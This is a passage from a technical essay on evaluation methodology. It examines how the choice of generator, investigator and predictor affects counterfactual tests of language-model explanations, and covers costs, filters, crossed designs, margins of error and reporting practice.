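| Edit to the prompt | Error rate after the edit | Change in points | Label under the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 | True |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% | 43 | Discarded |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 | Discarded |
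| Add a comment on what the parameters do | 73% | 13 | False |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% | 7 | False |

The second row shows why measured labels are safer than the investigator's opinion. Opus listed that experiment as evidence against one of its hypotheses, that Gemma avoided pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful. Yet asking for bugs halved the error rate. If Opus had supplied the label, the test might have included this edit as one that makes no difference.

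The gap between the thresholds also protects against noise. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, the measured change between two batches of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 points, so an edit with no effect would almost never appear to move the rate by 50 points. Edits with medium effects are more likely to be misclassified. If an edit really lowers the rate from 65% to 35%, the measured change would still be 15 points or less about one time in nine, and the claim would then count as false.

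Three filters, all run by models, remove claims that would make poor test items. One drops claims without a concrete cause, such as the claim that a combination of story elements makes the model pick a certain name. Another has an agent redo the edit from its written description and keeps the claim if the result repeats. The last removes claims based on edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, the concreteness filter and a step that balanced true and false claims cut the number of claims from 4,433 to 1,637. The other two filters reduced it to 1,294.

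The concreteness filter favours behaviour that a reader could plausibly predict. To check whether this affected their results, Karvonen and colleagues repeated their main analyses on the unfiltered claims. None of the three tools they tested for reading a model's internal activity helped predictors, with or without the filter.

Filtering did change one comparison slightly. Models trained to predict their own reactions to edits had about the same AUROC as Opus 4.8 on the filtered claims, but beat it by 0.015 and 0.033 on the unfiltered ones. AUROC is 1 when a predictor rates every true claim as more likely than every false one, and 0.5 for random guessing. The filters had removed many of the vague cases in which training helped most.

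Each investigation costs about $1.90 in Opus model fees: $0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for verification. A full run costs about $3,300, or roughly $2.55 for each of Gemma's 1,294 final claims, excluding the cost of running Gemma. Most of the verification cost comes from repeating the review five times, which the researchers think is probably unnecessary. They also report that Qwen3.5-397B ran successful investigations at less than a tenth of the cost of Opus.

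### What the investigator still decides

Karvonen and colleagues argue that the labels "are valid regardless of investigator capability" because they come from repeated runs. This is mostly right about individual labels, because once someone has fixed an edit and a way of recognizing the behaviour, the measured change doesn't depend on who proposed them.

But a model also writes the yes/no question that defines the behaviour, and another model answers it. In the Gemma case, a response that gives no range at all counts as free of the error under this question, so an edit that only stopped Gemma from stating a range would appear to correct its mistake. The verification step checks whether the question fairly captures the behaviour, but a model does that check too.

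The investigator has more influence over which claims enter the test. It determines what counts as unexpected, and the researchers say this screening took the most manual work because early versions flagged dull and repetitive behaviour. It also selects which edits to try. The false claims are hard to spot because Opus selected those edits as promising. A weaker investigator might try more far-fetched edits, which a predictor could easily dismiss.

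In an invented example, a predictor correctly classifies 75% of true claims, 70% of plausible false ones and 95% of far-fetched false ones. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, it scores 72.5% if all the false claims are plausible. If another investigator supplies a test where half of the false claims are far-fetched, the score rises to about 79%, although every label in both tests is correct.

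Because of the thresholds, the starting rate is also a clue to whether a claim is true. If a behaviour occurs 40% of the time, removing it completely changes the rate by only 40 points, which is too little for the claim to count as true. A claim with a low starting rate is therefore more likely to be false, and the predictor is given that rate. Comparing the predictor with and without an explanation cancels some of this advantage, since the rate is available both times.

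The claims also differ between target models. The same 4,714 prompts yielded 1,497 final claims for Qwen3-8B and 1,076 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, because more capable models showed fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. A difference in how predictable two models are could therefore come from differences in their final claims.

Karvonen and colleagues varied the predictor. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained nothing from the three tools. Without the tools, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 (0.819 against 0.814), so there is no sign that Opus had an advantage on claims that Opus models helped produce. But every evaluation set had the same investigator, Opus 4.6. The study still needs a test that gives the same prompts to a second investigator and compares the predictors' scores on the two sets of claims. At the prices above, that would cost a few thousand dollars at most.

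### Taking counterfactuals from existing data

Mayne and colleagues avoid using a generator in their main experiment by finding pairs of similar cases in existing datasets. They first sort numbers into categories, for example by dividing weekly working hours into part-time, full-time, overtime and excessive. They then pair records that differ in only one or two features (a Hamming distance of one or two). Two people in the census data might differ only in education and working hours. A template turns each record into a short description.

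The method skips any record with fewer than ten such neighbours. From the remaining neighbours, it selects cases with different true outcomes, such as patients with and without heart disease. The researchers sampled 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets.

They object to counterfactuals that are impossible, irrelevant or tests of world knowledge. They also point out that most earlier methods change one concept at a time and so can't test how factors combine. For example, a model might treat a patient's age as important only when there is also chest pain, and a test that never changes both at once could miss this.

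This objection applies only to single changes, since a generator could change two features if asked. CHIVE, by contrast, removes edits that change several things so that it can isolate a cause. Both choices are reasonable, because single changes test whether an explanation names the right factor, while double changes test whether it helps when factors interact.

Existing data makes models easier to compare because every target model gets the same 7,000 pairs, whereas in Chen and colleagues' study, different explanations led to different questions. No generator's tendencies affect the main test, and researchers can rerun it on a new model without new questions.

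This design limits the range of tasks. Six of the seven datasets are tables with 8 to 13 features, and every task has two possible answers. Text rarely comes in pairs that differ in one or two known respects. When Mayne and colleagues moved to written questions about social stereotypes, they went back to having a model write the counterfactuals. They regard free-form answers as an open problem.

Two of the seven datasets also contain no real cases, because the employee records are synthetic and a program generated the dilemmas about self-driving cars. Mayne and colleagues objected to the combination of an executive job and low pay, which is missing from the simulated employee records, but its absence there is weak evidence about real employees.

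In this design, researchers make the choices that would otherwise be left to the generator, including the datasets, the categories and the limit of two features. The census categories put everyone from 25 to 54 in one age group, so the test can't show whether a model treats a 26-year-old and a 50-year-old differently. Skipping records with few neighbours probably removes unusual people, for whom a model's explanation might matter most.

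Nobody chooses the pairs to test what a particular explanation claims. If each pair differs in two of the 13 features in the heart disease data, and every feature is equally likely to differ, only about 15% of pairs would directly test an explanation that rests on one symptom. The other pairs test only whether the predictor can tell that the answer should stay the same.

### Using several predictors

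The results of a study without a generator still depend on its predictors. Mayne and colleagues used five predictors and averaged their results. They checked whether the choice of predictor affected the ranking of the 18 target models by calculating Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that Bloom's developers also used. W was 0.75, which corresponds to an average pairwise correlation of about 0.69 between the predictors' rankings. This agreement is strong, but not strong enough to rely on a single predictor when comparing models with similar results.

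They also averaged smaller groups of predictors and compared the groups' rankings. Agreement was much higher, but part of the increase is automatic because the groups overlap (any two groups of four share three members). The last column estimates what W would be if the individual predictors agreed only by chance.

| Predictors in each group | Reported W | Approximate W from chance and overlap |
|---|---|---|
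| 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.861 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.906 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.80 |

The figure of 0.950 therefore means that removing any one of these five predictors hardly changes the ranking. Most of the changes occurred in the middle, among models whose scores were too close to separate. A different set of five predictors could still produce a different ranking.

Predictors may also favour explanations from target models in their own family. Mayne and colleagues checked the results visually and report that the Gemma predictor seemed to favour Gemma's explanations, the two OpenAI predictors showed no such preference, and the Gemini predictor rated Gemini's explanations relatively low. Every target family except Claude had a related predictor. Averaging across the five predictors dilutes such preferences, but it can't remove mistakes they all make, such as their tendency to expect a changed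 answer when the answer stayed the same.

### Varying the generator and the predictor together

None of these studies varies the generator, the generation prompt and the predictor together. Hong and Roth compared three generators but gave them the same prompt. Mayne and colleagues varied the predictor and, in a smaller test, the prompt for explanations. Karvonen and colleagues varied the predictor but used only one investigator.

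A crossed design combines every option for one choice with every option for the others. Its main benefit is that it reveals effects that occur only in certain combinations. Hong and Roth's results form a small crossed design with three generators and two predictors. These are the gains, in points, from GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations:

| Questions by | GPT-4.1 as predictor | GPT-3.5-turbo as predictor | Average |
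|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.5 | 30.1 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.3 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4 | 14.9 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Average | 17.8 | 31.1 | 24.4 |

With GPT-4.1 as the only predictor, the gain from explanations differs by up to 5.6 points across the three question generators. Averaged over both predictors, it differs by only 1.3 points, because GPT-4's questions produced the smallest gain with one predictor and the largest with the other. A researcher who used only one predictor would have concluded that GPT-4's questions were generally better or worse at showing the benefit of explanations, depending on the predictor. But with two predictors, the close averages could be a coincidence, and they don't show the 13-point difference between the predictors.

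A crossed design doesn't have to use more questions. Suppose a study has 100 explanations and can ask 900 questions. For each explanation, the researchers could request one question from each combination of three generators and three prompts, instead of nine questions from one generator. The target model would answer 900 questions either way. Using three predictors instead of one would triple the number of predictions, but predictions usually take little compute.

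Researchers then have to decide how to combine the results. Silencer's algorithm gives more weight to tests that agree with the others, which helps if the outlying test is a bad one. Equal weights are safer when the aim is to measure how much generators differ, because giving the outlier less weight would hide part of that difference.

### A margin of error for the choice of generator

The gains with GPT-4.1 can also show how uncertain a result is when the generator could have been a different model. As proportions, they are 0.205, 0.180 and 0.149, with a mean of 0.178 and a standard deviation of 0.028. A 95% interval for the average over similar generators is:

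**interval** = mean ± t × standard deviation ÷ √(number of generators)

= 0.178 ± 4.30 × 0.028 ÷ √3 = 0.178 ± 0.070

The interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.25. The multiplier t is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three values give a poor estimate of how much generators vary. If the standard deviation stayed the same, five generators would reduce the margin from 7 points to 3.5, and ten would reduce it to 2.

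Using normalized gain instead of raw gain also helps, because normalizing corrects for the ceiling effect. The same calculation for normalized gain gives a mean of 43% and an interval from 36% to 50%. That margin is about 15% of the mean, compared with 39% for raw gain.

The calculation assumes that the three generators are independent, random draws from the population of generators the researcher cares about, and that gains across that population are roughly normally distributed. Three values are too few to check the distribution, and the generators are probably not independent, since OpenAI made two of them. The interval also applies only to this target model, type of explanation, dataset, generation prompt and predictor.

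Statisticians disagree about whether to treat models as a random sample. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats prompt wordings as random but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose models on purpose and don't want to generalize to all models. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its raters as random, on the grounds that they represent a larger group of possible raters.

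A researcher who claims only that GPT-4's explanations helped on questions by these three generators can report the three gains, from 14.9 to 20.5 points, without this interval. To claim that the explanations help in general, the researcher needs to allow for untested generators, which the interval does roughly.

More questions from the same generator can't provide that allowance. In a simplified form of Messing's formula, the uncertainty has two parts:

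**variance of the average gain** = (variance between generators ÷ number of generators) + (variance between questions ÷ total number of questions)

Adding questions shrinks only the second part. The table gives the standard error in points for an invented study where the standard deviation is 2.8 points between generators and 60 points between questions. The 60-point figure is large because the gain on a single question can only be −100, 0 or 100 points.

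| Total questions | One generator | Three generators | Six generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Three generators with 2,000 questions give a more precise estimate than one generator with 10,000. A researcher with a single generator wouldn't notice the imprecision, because the usual formula for the standard error includes only differences between questions, not differences between generators. With 10,000 questions from one generator, the formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points, when the true figure is 2.9.

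Messing showed the same effect with data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' replies. He used language models as judges and simulated studies of different sizes, each with one judge and one prompt. A 95% interval should contain the average over all the judges and prompts 95% of the time. The usual intervals did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time. The extra data had narrowed them around the result for one judge and prompt.

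The design choice to vary most depends on the task. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance on one chatbot benchmark to judges under its default settings. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, Messing found that the questions accounted for about 80% and prompt wording for under 3%. None of these analyses varied the model that wrote the questions, so the percentages don't apply to counterfactual tests.

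Messing therefore recommends a small crossed pilot study to find the largest source of variation before spending the rest of the budget. For the safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the estimated standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as the original and cut the standard error by only about 5% more.

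When a study uses several prompts, they all have to set the same task. One of Messing's MMLU prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ended before giving an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from under 3% to 70%. Similarly, "write a follow-up question" and "write a follow-up question that reverses the answer" set up different counterfactual tests, so an average of their results would not describe either test.

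### What a study should disclose

Few studies can afford to vary everything, but any study can report enough for readers to judge how much its result depends on the generator:

- the exact version of every model and the job it did
- the full generation prompt, including worked examples, and what the generator could read
- how many questions the generator wrote, how many each filter removed, and the results without the filters
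- the predictor's instructions, whether it could decline to guess, and its accuracy without explanations
- the result for each combination of generator, prompt and predictor, as well as the average
- every generator and prompt the researchers tried, including any they left out
- which sources of variation the margin of error covers
- the questions, explanations and target model's answers

Several of these studies already do part of this. Karvonen and colleagues released their unfiltered claims along with the filter code, so other researchers can apply stricter filters or none. Hong and Roth published their prompts and tables of separate results for every condition. Readers can use those tables to recalculate the gains under a different scoring rule and to find the internally inconsistent rows.

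Listing unsuccessful attempts matters because reporting only the best result overstates the average gain. If gains vary across generators with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, a researcher who tries three generators and reports only the largest gain will overstate the average by about 2.4 points. With ten generators, the overstatement is about 4.3 points.

A margin of error can mislead readers who don't know which sources of variation it covers. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of models that work through a computer's command line, reflect only variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals clearly separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. When Messing also counted variation between tasks and between the programs that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.
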